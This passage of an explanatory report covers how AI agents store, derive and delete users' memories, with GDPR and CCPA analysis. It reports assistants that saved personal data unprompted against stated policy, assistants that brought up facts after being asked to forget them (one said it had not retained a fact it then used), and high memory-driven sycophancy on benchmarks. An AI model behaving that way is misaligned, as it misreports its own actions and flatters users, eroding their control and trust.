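# Retention and deletion in the memory of AI agents

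## What an agent remembers and where the copies are

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks such as reading email, searching the web, editing files and placing orders. The model retains nothing from earlier sessions. For an agent to know on Friday what a user told it on Monday, the software around the model has to save the information and include it in the model's input later. This external storage is the agent's persistent memory. It usually holds facts about the user, summaries of earlier work and logs of what the agent did.

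Persistent memory spares people from repeating themselves, but it also fills up with material that mattered for only one task. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with persistent memory and found that research concentrates more on accumulating and retrieving stored information than on governing or discarding it. Retention and deletion are therefore less studied. The problems they raise are how to tell what is worth keeping, where the copies of an item end up, and what it takes to delete them.

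### The path of one message

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives an example in which Alice tells her agent her new door code, 74200. That evening the agent stores the fact "Alice's door code is 74200" and a summary of the day. A week later it uses the summary to add an entry to its profile of Alice. Alice then asks it to forget her message. By now up to four texts contain the code: her message, and the fact, summary and profile entry that the agent wrote.

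Her message is a source item, an input that the agent received; a tool result or a document would be one too. The fact, the summary and the profile entry are derived items, which the system made from other items. (Lineage is the record of which came from which.)

The message first enters the prompt, the text that the model reads before it replies. This copy has to last only as long as the exchange. But if the assistant answers "Got it, 74200", the conversation contains the code twice, and later replies can repeat it again. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) gave a small OpenAI model only the five most recent messages at each turn. The user stated their location in the first message, and it still appeared in the eighth, when the first was no longer in the prompt, because a reply in between had repeated it.

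The software also saves the conversation in a session log, so that Alice can reopen the chat and the operator can investigate when something goes wrong. The log can also be a source of memories. *Memory architecture*, from the documentation of the open-source agent OpenClaw, describes a background process that reads the transcripts of finished sessions for anything worth keeping.

The next step is extraction. For example, mem0, an open-source memory layer for agents, looks up older memories related to the new messages and passes both to a language model, which writes new facts, revises old ones or produces a summary. These short texts are used because they take less computation to search and less space in a prompt than whole transcripts. Since the prompt includes older memories, the model can carry information from them into new ones. The profile entry can therefore contain Alice's code even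 though her message wasn't in the prompt when the model wrote the entry.

In one run on LoCoMo, a test set of long conversations, Ameur and colleagues counted 967 derived memories from 2,795 turns. Derived memories don't always keep the details. When the researchers planted 35 secrets, a fairly small model copied 14 of them exactly into derived memories and recorded at least the topic of 22. So a daily summary might contain the code 74200 or only the fact that Alice has a new code, and someone has to read the summary to find out which.

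For each memory, the software then computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and adds it to a search index. A search for "how does the courier get in?" can then find the door-code fact even though the two share hardly a word. Embeddings work less well for exact strings, so OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes a search that combines them with keyword matching, which needs the text itself in an index. An attacker can recover much of the original text from its embedding, so the numbers protect it less than their appearance suggests. OpenClaw also caches embeddings to avoid computing them again.

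A model can ruin its own notes when it rewrites them, so many systems keep a history of changes. OpenClaw stores the previous text of its long-term memory file each time it accepts a rewrite. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that the company's service for agent developers saves every change to a memory as a separate version, so that a developer can audit the changes or restore an earlier state. The service keeps these versions for 30 days, and the recent ones for longer. "Deleting a memory doesn't delete its versions," according to Anthropic's reference page *Delete a Memory*. To remove the old text, the developer has to send a separate "redact" command, which preserves the record of who changed what and when. Ameur and colleagues read the code of mem0 version 2.2.1 and found that its delete operation copies the deleted text into a history table.

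Backups copy all of this at intervals, in case a disk fails or somebody deletes the wrong thing, so last night's backup contains the door code as it was then.

The code for Alice's front door might also end up in a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, a law firm's guide to AI memory, distinguish what a model learned in training, what it has in front of it during a conversation, and what the application keeps for later. Only the first is in the weights, and talking to a model does not change them. But a company can train a later model on the conversations it has stored, to improve the model for everyone rather than to help with Alice's front door. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use both chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models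 while the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. By default, it does not train on content from business, enterprise or education workspaces.

### Working data and retained knowledge

Whether the agent should still have the code next month depends on why it has it. Working data is data an agent needs for the current task and has no agreed reason to keep afterwards. Retained knowledge is data it keeps across sessions for a stated purpose. The two differ in purpose and duration, which can't be determined from the content alone.

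If Alice tells her agent "My new door code is 74200", the message doesn't show how long the agent should keep the code. If it opens the lobby of a holiday flat and she mentions it so that the agent can pass it to a courier on Thursday, the agent has no reason to keep it once the parcel has arrived. If it opens her own building and she wants it on every delivery order, it is retained knowledge, at least until she moves or the landlord changes the lock. One message can also contain both kinds of information. For example, the agent can delete the code after the delivery, but a remark that couriers never find the side entrance may be worth keeping for years.

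Products tend to separate working data from retained knowledge by where an item is stored. OpenClaw calls its dated daily notes the "working layer" and reserves a separate file, MEMORY.md, for durable facts and decisions. A scheduled process called dreaming distils useful material from the notes into that file, but the notes stay on disk, where the agent can search them. A door code in the notes can therefore remain long after the delivery it was needed for, when it is no longer working data in the sense used here but has not become retained knowledge.

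ChatGPT has a background process of the same name, and an example in *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of the June 2026 version, shows another way a short-lived fact can stay in memory. A user in Singapore asks for somewhere to have dinner tonight. With older memory systems, ChatGPT might go on assuming that the user was in Singapore after the trip had ended. The new one revises "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". This makes the memory accurate, but it also turns a detail of one trip into an entry in the user's travel history, which the user may have no use for.

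### Five meanings of "forget"

When Alice says "forget my door code", she could be asking for any of five things.

The weakest form of deletion is suppression, which hides an item from answers or search but keeps it in storage. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option is an example. OpenAI states that it reduces future references to the information but does not delete the original source. That may be enough for a user who is tired of hearing about an old job, but it does little for someone worried about a data breach.

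Logical deletion marks or removes a record so that the software no longer returns it, though its bytes may remain on the disk. Ding and colleagues title their discussion of forgetting "deletion as a retrieval edit, not an erasure". Logical deletion is enough for some purposes. Ohrimenko, for example, counts a message as deleted once the model can no longer receive it in a prompt, whatever happens to the bytes.

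Carefully built logical deletion can remove many of the copies of a memory. The forget command described in OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* removes tracked entries that came from a chosen session, along with their index rows, cached embeddings and the stored earlier versions of the memory file. It also adds the session to a list of forgotten sessions, because the next background run could otherwise extract the same fact again from the surviving transcript. Similarly, if a ChatGPT user turns memory off and later turns it back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from chats still in the history. OpenClaw's command does not delete the original transcript, untracked paraphrases or external backups, and OpenClaw says that its records of forgotten sessions "do not establish physical or cryptographic erasure".

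Physical overwriting replaces the bytes themselves. The operator has to know every place they are stored and be able to write there, which is hard with rented storage or old backups. Cryptographic erasure doesn't require finding the copies. The system encrypts the data from the start, and the operator erases it by destroying the key, which makes every copy encrypted under that key unreadable wherever it is. Copies under other keys stay readable, so if Alice's message and the daily summary have separate keys, destroying the message's key doesn't erase the summary.

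Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from a model's weights. It is relevant to the door code only if somebody has trained a model on Alice's conversations. In that case, none of the other four methods would change what the model learned.

| Kind of forgetting | Copies of the door code it reaches | Copies it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | None; only answers or search results change | All of them |
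| Logical deletion | Live records that the command covers: log, fact, summary, profile entry, index entries | Leftover bytes on disk, backups, and any history or derived item outside the command's scope |
| Physical overwriting | The bytes in each location the operator overwrites | Copies in every other location; trained weights |
| Cryptographic erasure | Every copy encrypted under the destroyed key, including those in backups | Unencrypted copies, copies under other keys, trained weights |
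| Machine unlearning | The code's influence on a model's weights, as far as the method works | Everything in persistent memory, logs and backups |

Some copies are out of reach of all five. If the agent has already sent 74200 to a courier company, no change to Alice's memory store will remove the company's copy. If she also mentioned the code in a second message, the agent will still have it after forgetting the first.

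### Saved memories and chat history in current assistants

Users of the big consumer assistants mostly see only two stores: saved memories, which are short statements about the user, and a chat history, which the assistant can search or draw on for context. The door code may be in both.

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 with saved memories only, and a year later it could also draw on past chats. The newest version maintains a broad summary of the user in the background. OpenAI says that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it, and that deleting a saved memory leaves mentions of the information in past conversations. To remove the code, Alice would have to delete the saved memory and the chat in which she first gave it, then check the memory summary, her other chats (including archived ones), her uploaded files and any connected apps. She cannot use the summary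 to confirm that the code is gone, because it may omit details that ChatGPT can still use.

Claude's arrangement is similar. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, from August 2026, announced that Claude now adds topics to memory during a conversation; before that, it summarised conversations after they ended. Searching past chats is a separate function with its own switch. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that deleting a conversation does not remove the memory entries that came from it. If Alice turns memory off for a single chat and gives the code there, Claude saves nothing to memory, but the chat stays in her history and Claude can find it when she asks about past conversations. An incognito chat is saved to neither memory nor chat history, although on Team and Enterprise plans the organisation's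 data exports still include it.

Gemini keeps what the user has asked it to save on a page called "Personal context". Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes controls on that page to edit the saved information, delete it or switch it off. Referring back to past chats is a separate feature. According to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*, deleting a chat also deletes the documents and apps created in it, along with the matching activity record.

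Ohrimenko tested what happens when a user relies on one store and overlooks the other. ChatGPT brought up a fact in the next interaction after being asked to forget it. Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, said it would not retain a fact that the user had removed from its saved memories, but still referred to it because the chat history contained it. In Gemini, the user deleted the individual prompts that mentioned living in Paris, but the remaining replies still revealed the city. These are single demonstrations without failure rates, and companies often change such features. The vendors acknowledged the reports.

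## What data-protection law requires of an agent's memory

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It has applied since 2018, and the United Kingdom kept a version of it after leaving the EU. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. The GDPR has no special rules for agents, but Loomba and Leong point out that what an application saves about its users is usually in storage that its software can query, so in law it resembles an ordinary customer database more than the contents of a trained model.

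The number 74200 identifies nobody by itself, but it is personal data when stored under Alice's account as her door code. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explains in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) that information about an object, such as a house, can relate to a person through the purpose or effect of its use. The code clearly relates to Alice in this way because it opens her front door.

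### A purpose for each copy

Three principles in Article 5 of the GDPR affect how long an agent may remember something. Purpose limitation requires a controller to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to use it later in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation restricts the data to what those purposes require. Storage limitation allows the controller to keep the data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purposes require.

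Under these principles, the distinction between working data and retained knowledge has legal force. If the door code was working data, the operator has to delete it after the delivery, even if Alice never asks, unless there is another lawful purpose for keeping it.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) wrote in January 2026, in *Data protection and privacy risks*, that organisations should not give agents access to information just because it might be useful later. It also warned that organisations could define their purposes broadly enough to cover anything an agent might do. Some of the people the ICO consulted wanted users to choose in advance what an agent can see, while others preferred wide access from the start because context makes agents more useful. The ICO sided with managed access. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that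 the ICO's document is explicitly not formal guidance.

Spain's regulator, the AEPD, is more specific in its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), which applies minimisation to each operation separately. For example, an agent needs the recipient's name to send an email but not to check its grammar, and it has no reason to analyse the text when sending it. By the same reasoning, the agent needs the code when it books Alice's courier but not when it writes the daily summary. The AEPD also considers an agent that handles customer complaints. Remembering past cases may help it give better answers, but the controller has to ask whether those memories need to contain the customers' personal data.

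Applied to the copies of the door code, the Article 5 questions give roughly these answers:

| Copy | Purpose that could justify it | When that purpose ends |
|---|---|---|
| Message in the prompt | Arranging the delivery | When the task is over |
| Chat history | Letting Alice reopen the conversation | When she deletes the chat |
| Operator's activity log | Investigating faults and attacks | After a set period; the log seldom needs the code itself |
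| Extracted fact or profile entry | Filling in delivery orders | On Thursday for one parcel; when Alice moves or the lock changes for a standing instruction |
| Daily summary | Continuing unfinished work | When the work is over; the summary can usually omit the digits |
| Embedding and index entry | Finding the text they represent | When that text goes |
| Earlier versions of a memory | Undoing a bad rewrite | After a short recovery period |
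| Backup | Recovering from a disk failure or an attack | When a newer backup replaces it |
| Training data for a later model | Improving the product for everyone | Unrelated to the delivery; this use needs its own legal basis |

Many organisations have not done this exercise for much simpler systems. In 2025, 32 European regulators examined how controllers handle erasure, and 764 controllers answered their questionnaire. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) describes one controller that could not tell which retention period belonged to which activity, so it applied the longest period to every activity. Others kept a matrix listing each type of data with its legal basis and retention period.

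Regulators act against companies that keep personal data longer than they need it. Malta's regulator ordered a vehicle insurer to erase the details of someone who had asked for a quotation but never bought a policy, since no law required the insurer to keep them. A door code given for one delivery is a similar case. Finland's regulator fined a parking company €75,000, partly for failing to delete data it no longer needed. A court reduced the fine to €70,000.

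### When Alice asks for erasure

Article 17 gives people the right to have a controller erase "personal data concerning him or her" on any of six grounds. The most obvious one for Alice is that the operator no longer needs the code for the purpose for which it was collected. If the operator relied on her consent and has no other legal basis, withdrawing that consent is another ground. Exceptions include legal duties to keep data and the defence of legal claims. The UK version, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, likewise requires erasure "without undue delay".

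The right covers data about Alice whether or not she supplied it, so it includes the fact, summary and profile entry that the agent wrote, as long as they still contain something about her. Article 19 also requires the operator to tell recipients of the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the agent sent 74200 to a courier company, the operator normally has to pass the request on.

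Article 12 requires the controller to tell Alice, without undue delay and within one month at the latest, what it has done about her request. It can take two more months for complex or numerous requests if it explains the delay within the first month. If it refuses, it must give reasons and tell her that she can complain to a regulator or go to court. Even if the agent immediately replies "I've forgotten it", the operator hasn't complied if the code is still in the summary.

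Sometimes the operator needs time to decide whether Alice is entitled to erasure. The EDPB suggests restricting processing under Article 18 in the meantime, which means the operator keeps the data but stops using it for most purposes.

It also helps Alice to know what the operator holds, but memory pages may not show her all of it. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) gave invented people's details to five commercial agents and found that the visible memory contained on average about 20% fewer personal attributes than the agents had stored. All five also disclosed some data after deletion. Article 15 gives Alice a separate right to request a copy of her data from the company, and the EDPB's list of good practices includes letting people do this before they request erasure.

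Backups are harder to fit into this timetable. The EDPB accepts that changing a backup may be unwise, because it needs to be intact when something goes wrong. In that case the controller should keep track of erasure requests and apply them to any system it restores. Half of the responding regulators had concerns about backups. Some controllers waited for a new backup to overwrite the old one, for instance after a month, and others deleted data in stages over long periods. One regulator found it difficult to conclude that staged deletion happened without undue delay. The EDPB says it may issue guidance on what "undue delay" means for backups.

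### Whether hiding an item counts as erasure

The GDPR does not define erasure. An agent's operator usually holds both the search index and the text, so removing the door code from search leaves the operator with a copy of it. A defender of suppression could cite the EU Court of Justice's 2014 Google Spain ruling, under which a search engine may have to remove links from the results for a person's name even if the linked page stays online. But removing the links was enough there because the list of results was the search engine's own processing, and somebody else published the page.

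UK practice offers a better argument for logical deletion. The ICO's general guidance on erasure allows a controller to put data in backups "beyond use" until it can overwrite them, provided it does not use the data for any other purpose in the meantime. This only allows a delay, and the controller must still delete the data eventually.

The EDPB's report states that partial masking and basic pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes, do not meet the GDPR's requirements for deletion. It also cites the Nowak case, in which the Court described erasing an exam script as destroying it. But the EDPB calls one staged method "interesting". In this method, a tool moves a person's data to a separate system that employees can't reach when the retention period ends, and permanently erases it a month later.

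On this evidence, suppression alone does not satisfy Article 17, while logical deletion can be a step towards erasure if the data is then actually removed. Prompting the model to disregard stored information is even less adequate, and the AEPD distinguishes it from switching off storage.

An operator can also respond by making the data anonymous, since the GDPR no longer applies once nobody can realistically connect it to a person. The operator might delete the code and Alice's identity but keep a count of failed deliveries. Many controllers overestimate how anonymous their data is. For example, the remark that couriers never find the side entrance could still identify Alice if she is the only customer with one.

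### Inferences, embeddings and model weights

An agent can infer from a delivery request that Alice will be away on Thursday. She didn't say so, and the inference may be wrong, but it is about her and could affect how the agent treats her. The usual view is that such an inference is personal data. But in its 2014 decision in YS, the Court held that a legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself personal data, although the facts about the applicant in it were. An agent's working notes could contain a similar mixture of general reasoning and facts about Alice. Her profile entry is more clearly personal data, because its purpose is to describe her.

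To test whether a summary or statistic relates to a particular person, the EDPB proposes comparing it with one produced by the same process from the same data, but without anything about that person. An observer tries to infer some property of the person from each version. If the inference works equally well from both, it comes from knowledge about people in general. If it works only from the version that included the person's data, it depends on their records, and the output relates to them.

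For example, the statement "couriers often need an entry code" would remain if Alice's data were removed, but "this customer's code is 74200" would not. The EDPB recommends comparing the results with and without the person's data when nobody can trace how an inference came about. This is easy for a daily summary, which the operator can generate twice, but a large model would have to be trained a second time.

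Embeddings raise the question of whose ability to identify Alice counts, which the Court addressed in EDPS v SRB in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names. The Court held that such coded data is not automatically personal for every recipient, because a recipient may have no realistic way to identify the people who commented. But the SRB could identify them, so it had to tell them about the recipient when it collected their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them too.

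Someone who obtained a single unlabelled embedding could argue from this ruling that it was anonymous in their hands. The operator of Alice's agent would have a weaker case, since it stores the embedding under her account and normally keeps the text beside it. A company that hosts the embeddings for the operator can't rely on its own inability to identify her, because a processor takes the controller's perspective, according to the EDPB. If the hosting company decided to use the embeddings for its own research, its own means of identifying people would matter, including hiring someone else to do it. Since attackers can recover text from embeddings, their numerical form alone doesn't make them anonymous.

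The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a proposed package of amendments to EU digital laws, would rewrite the definition of personal data in line with the SRB ruling. In a joint opinion of February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, welcomed much of the package but expressed what the National Law Review called "marked unease" about this part. The EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines, adopted five months later, still use the existing definition. The consultation on them ends on 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

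Regulators have disagreed most openly about whether model weights contain personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data-protection commissioner argued in a discussion paper that large language models store no personal data, because training breaks text into fragments and turns them into statistical relationships. On that view, Alice has rights over the chats a company trained on and over a model's output about her, but not over the weights.

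The EDPB took a different position in Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December. It declined to treat every model trained on personal data as anonymous. A developer has to show that the likelihood of extracting training data from the model, or of obtaining it through ordinary queries, is insignificant, and regulators judge this case by case. If a company trained its model unlawfully, regulators can order the company to erase data or even the model. Jarin and colleagues quote draft guidance in which the ICO says that rectification or erasure may be impossible without retraining or deleting the model.

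The EDPB's approach fits the evidence better, since models can reproduce some of their training text word for word. But it doesn't imply that every model contains Alice's code. If the code appeared only once in a vast training set, it may have left no recoverable trace, and any trace it did leave is technically difficult to remove.

### Who is responsible for the agent

An agent can't be a controller, however independently it acts. The ICO stresses that organisations remain responsible for the data their agents use. If Alice's employer runs an agent to manage deliveries, the employer is the controller because it decides the purpose of the processing. According to the AEPD, an outside company that supplies the model or the entire agent will usually be the employer's processor. If that company also uses the conversations for its own purposes, such as training its next model, it acts as a controller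 for that use and needs a legal basis for it.

The provider of a consumer assistant has more control. It designs the memory, decides what the software extracts by default and sets the retention periods for logs. Alice chooses what to type and which settings to change, but that doesn't make the provider a processor carrying out her instructions.

Suppose instead that Alice runs an open-source agent on her own computer. The GDPR exempts what a person does in a "purely personal or household activity", so she has no controller's duties when she stores her own door code. The exemption does not cover the companies whose services the agent calls. Nor does it cover Alice if she rents out a holiday flat and the agent remembers her guests' names and arrival times, because she is then running a business. Notes about friends for her private use are more likely to qualify, although the Court reads the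 exemption narrowly and in 2014 refused to apply it to a home security camera that also filmed the street.

The AEPD considers the division of roles simple when a company runs the agent entirely on its own machines, because nobody else handles the data. But most agents call outside services, and each service may keep a log. A model that serves several departments can accumulate prompts from all of them, including details of people with no connection to the company. The AEPD recommends that such shared components not record the contents of prompts, and that each activity keep its own log if it needs one.

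### California and the Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no general federal counterpart to the GDPR. The closest state law is the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which applies to businesses above certain thresholds of size or data use. These businesses must limit their collection, use and retention of personal information to what is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purpose for which they collected it, or to a compatible purpose they have disclosed. The accompanying regulations take into account what the consumer would reasonably expect. For example, someone who gives an agent a code for Thursday's courier probably doesn't expect the agent to still have it in a profile a year later.

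California's deletion right is narrower than Europe's because it covers only personal information that the business collected "from the consumer". The CCPA treats inferences used to build a profile as personal information, so Alice can ask to see them, but her right to have them deleted is less certain because the business produced them. The deletion right more clearly covers a profile entry that repeats her door code than a guess about her income. The law also lets a business keep data for internal uses that match the consumer's reasonable expectations, an exception with no direct equivalent in Article 17.

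In California, a business has 45 days to respond to a deletion request and can extend this by another 45. California's rule on backups is more definite than the EU's. A business can delay deletion from a backup until it restores the backup to an active system, or next accesses it for a sale, disclosure or commercial purpose.

California has also legislated on whether a model can contain personal information, the question that divided Hamburg and the EDPB. AB 1008, in force since January 2025, provides that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". A company therefore can't dismiss a request on the ground that weights are only numbers. The amendment doesn't specify how to delete information from weights, or how readily a model must output a fact for the model to count as containing it.

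The Delete Act is less relevant to Alice's assistant than its name suggests, because it applies to data brokers, which sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. The Act created the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), through which Californians can send one deletion request to every registered broker. Brokers must start processing these requests in August 2026 and check for new ones at least every 45 days. Alice has a direct relationship with the company that runs her assistant, so she would have to send that company a separate request.

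The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices nationwide, and its case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company, resembles a failure of agent memory. Everalbum had promised to delete the photos of users who deactivated their accounts, but according to the FTC it kept them indefinitely. A 2021 settlement required the company to delete those photos, the face embeddings it had made without users' express consent, and the facial-recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

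In 2023 the FTC accused Amazon of keeping transcripts derived from children's Alexa recordings after deleting the recordings at their parents' request. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, and the settlement barred it from using data covered by deletion requests to improve its products.

The FTC acted against Everalbum because the company had obtained or kept data improperly, and the order stopped it from benefiting from that data. The FTC did not have to show that anyone could extract a particular photo from a model. This approach avoids the European argument about whether weights are personal data. However, such an order binds only the company named in it, and gives Alice no right to demand that a model be deleted.

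### The properties a memory system needs

Article 25 of the GDPR requires a controller to build data protection into a system from the start and, by default, to process only the data that each purpose requires. This default covers how much data is processed, how long it is stored and who can access it. An agent memory that keeps everything until the user changes a setting is hard to reconcile with this requirement.

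The system therefore needs to record a purpose and an end date for what it stores. The AEPD recommends setting separate retention periods for different kinds of data, letting unused entries expire, and making it possible to switch off persistent memory, if necessary only for individual risky steps. It also suggests dividing memory by activity, case and user, so that a credential given for one purpose doesn't turn up in work for another.

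To carry out Alice's request, the operator has to find every item about her, including those the agent wrote. This requires tracking each item's lineage, which the AEPD recommends under the heading of traceability. Detailed records of each access and change help with deletion, but the AEPD warns that logs form a "shadow memory" that can itself become a profile of the user. It is usually enough to record that the agent derived item B from item A, without copying the text of either into the log. The system then has to apply the deletion to derived items and indexes, and repeat it after restoring a backup. The EDPB also recommends that controllers verify an erasure and be able to demonstrate it.

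The GDPR does not specify a technical test for most of these requirements. For example, it sets no maximum recovery rate for a deleted memory and no number of times to overwrite a disk. It sets a one-month limit for a reply but does not define "without undue delay" as a fixed period. For anonymity, the EDPB requires the likelihood of identification to be insignificant rather than zero, and recommends reassessing it as technology improves. Article 25 requires measures that are appropriate given the state of the art, the cost and the risk to people. A small firm with one delivery agent and a company with hundreds of millions of users may therefore have to use different technical measures for Alice's door code.

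## Deciding what enters long-term memory

Data-protection law requires a purpose for each item an agent keeps. But the software usually has to decide what to save during a task, before anyone knows whether the agent will need the information again.

### Who decides to save something

An agent can write to its persistent memory for three reasons. A fixed rule may require it, such as an instruction to record every failed attempt at a task. The user may ask for it, as in "remember that I'm vegetarian". Or the model may judge that the information could be useful later.

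*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's stated policy for ChatGPT's memory. Under this policy, users can tell ChatGPT to remember something, and it may also save useful details unprompted. It should not save short-lived facts or sensitive data such as health information unless the user asks.

The researchers analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who had obtained their data under the GDPR and donated it. ChatGPT saves a memory by calling an internal tool named "bio", and these calls appear in the downloaded data. They found 2,050 memory entries and searched the user message before each one for words such as "remember", "store" and "note that". Only 84 entries (4%) followed such a request, and ChatGPT had saved the rest without being asked.

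A keyword search can miss requests, especially since the paper's search terms are English and most participants lived in continental Europe. But a larger study with a broader search got almost the same result. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowed for misspellings, and classed 95.36% of the entries as automatic. Neither figure measures how many entries were unwelcome. Someone who mentions being vegetarian while asking for a recipe may be glad not to have to repeat it.

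Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o label the entries using the GDPR's definitions. It found personal data in 28% of them, and data in specially protected categories, such as health and religion, in 7%. Even if all 84 requested entries had been in the protected categories, about 60 others would have violated OpenAI's stated policy. These figures are approximate, because human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's labels only 74% of the time on average. The 28% is probably too low as a legal estimate, since almost any statement about a user is personal data when it is stored under that user's account.

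Saving a statement can also change its meaning. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT turned questions about temporary symptoms into lasting descriptions, such as "User experiences a persistent dry cough". Such an entry doesn't show that the cough may have cleared up a week later. Both studies cover ChatGPT's older memory system, so the June 2026 version may behave differently.

### Stored facts in the wrong setting

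Someone who describes a cough to get medical advice may not want an assistant to bring it up when drafting their job application. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity (2004) explains why. *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as the view that privacy depends on whether information flows in keeping with social norms and roles. For example, a patient expects a doctor to discuss the cough with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer. An agent that uses one memory for every part of a person's life can easily carry information from one setting into another where it doesn't belong.

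CIMemories, a 2025 benchmark by Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues, tests whether models share stored personal information appropriately. It gives a model a user's profile and a task, such as writing to a particular recipient. Some details in the profile are necessary for the task, and others would be inappropriate to share. The benchmark covers 147 kinds of detail and checks which ones the model discloses. A model can't do well by withholding everything, because it would leave out the necessary details.

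Goel and colleagues used CIMemories to test whether further training affects this ability. They trained copies of several models on 3,000 office tasks. In one version of the training data, the assistant asked before using information from emails or files, and in the other it used whatever seemed relevant without asking. The assistant completed the tasks equally well in both versions, and neither contained an obvious privacy violation. The models trained to act without asking scored 15% lower on CIMemories on average, while the scores of those trained to ask barely changed. On a second privacy test, which involved agents using tools, the first group's scores fell by 70%. An operator that customises a model to be more proactive could therefore make it worse at handling memories it already has.

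*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured two ways in which memories can spoil an answer. One is leakage, where a memory from one part of the user's life affects an answer about another. The other is sycophancy, where the model agrees with a belief in the user's memory instead of answering objectively. For instance, a user with a stored belief that property always beats shares might ask for a neutral comparison of the two.

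Each test consists of a question and between 4 and 16 memories. There are 200 tests for leakage, 200 for sycophancy and 100 in which the model should use a memory. The last group catches models that avoid mistakes by ignoring memory altogether. For the first two groups, the researchers generated three answers to each question and counted a failure if another model judged any of them to be clearly affected. These are some of the results for 18 models:

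| Model | Leakage failures | Sycophancy failures | Failures to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

These percentages come from a search procedure that looked for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and one bad answer in three was enough to count as a failure, so they don't show how often everyday conversations go wrong. But the memories do cause much of the problem. When the researchers swapped them at random between tests, leakage failures fell to between a half and a twelfth of their previous level.

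The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, on PersistBench and found an average sycophancy failure rate of 96.5%.

### Filtering memories before each answer

One response is to save freely and filter later, giving the model only the memories relevant to the current question. Pulipaka and colleagues tried this by comparing each memory's embedding with the question's. With a strict threshold, leakage failures fell from 50% to 0% and sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%. But failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%, so the filter removed nearly all the benefit of having a memory. When a language model selected the memories instead, leakage fell to 31% with a smaller loss of usefulness, but sycophancy hardly changed.

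Organising the memories avoids some of this trade-off. Hannoon and colleagues grouped them under headings such as health, finance and family, without removing any. This reduced leakage by an average of 8.8 percentage points and slightly improved the use of helpful memories. But sycophancy stayed at around 95%. Headings may not reduce sycophancy much because a user's belief about investing is on topic when they ask about investments.

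In October 2026, Liu and Ding tested a more elaborate gate in *What to Admit and How to Present*. A language model classifies the retrieved memories in light of the question, and fixed rules then determine which ones enter the prompt and how the answering model may use them. In their example, the memory is that the user has owned bitcoin since 2013. If the user asks how to buy bitcoin, the memory suggests that they don't need a beginner's explanation. If they ask what to invest in, it doesn't show that bitcoin is a good choice, and it is irrelevant to a question about a CV.

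On 1,200 test questions, assessing each memory as a whole reduced failures by 6.7 percentage points compared with inserting every retrieved memory. Splitting memories into separate statements before assessing them reduced failures by 8.8 points. Both methods more often failed to use a preference when they should have, by 7.6 and 5.3 points respectively. The second method missed both targets the researchers had set for it before the experiment, which were an improvement of at least 10 points and no task losing more than 3 points of accuracy.

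The gates did worst when a stored claim contradicted evidence the model had been given. The claim misled the model in 91.7% of cases without a gate, in more than 82% with one, and in none when the model had no memory.

These gates are a form of suppression, because whatever they hold back remains in storage. They can improve answers, but they don't replace a decision about what to save.

### Six tests applied to a travel agent

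Suppose Alice uses an agent to book flights to Lisbon for herself and her colleague Ben. The agent receives her passport number, a one-time code that confirms the payment, her remark that she always wants an aisle seat, and an error message from the airline's booking tool. Then Alice writes that Ben is having chemotherapy and can't come. Six tests can help the agent decide which of these to keep.

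Before storing an item in long-term memory, the agent should be able to state a specific purpose for it beyond the current task. "It might be useful" is too vague, both legally and in practice.

**Expected life.** An item that will soon be wrong or useless, such as a payment code that works for minutes, belongs with the working data. A seat preference may last for years, so it can go in long-term memory.

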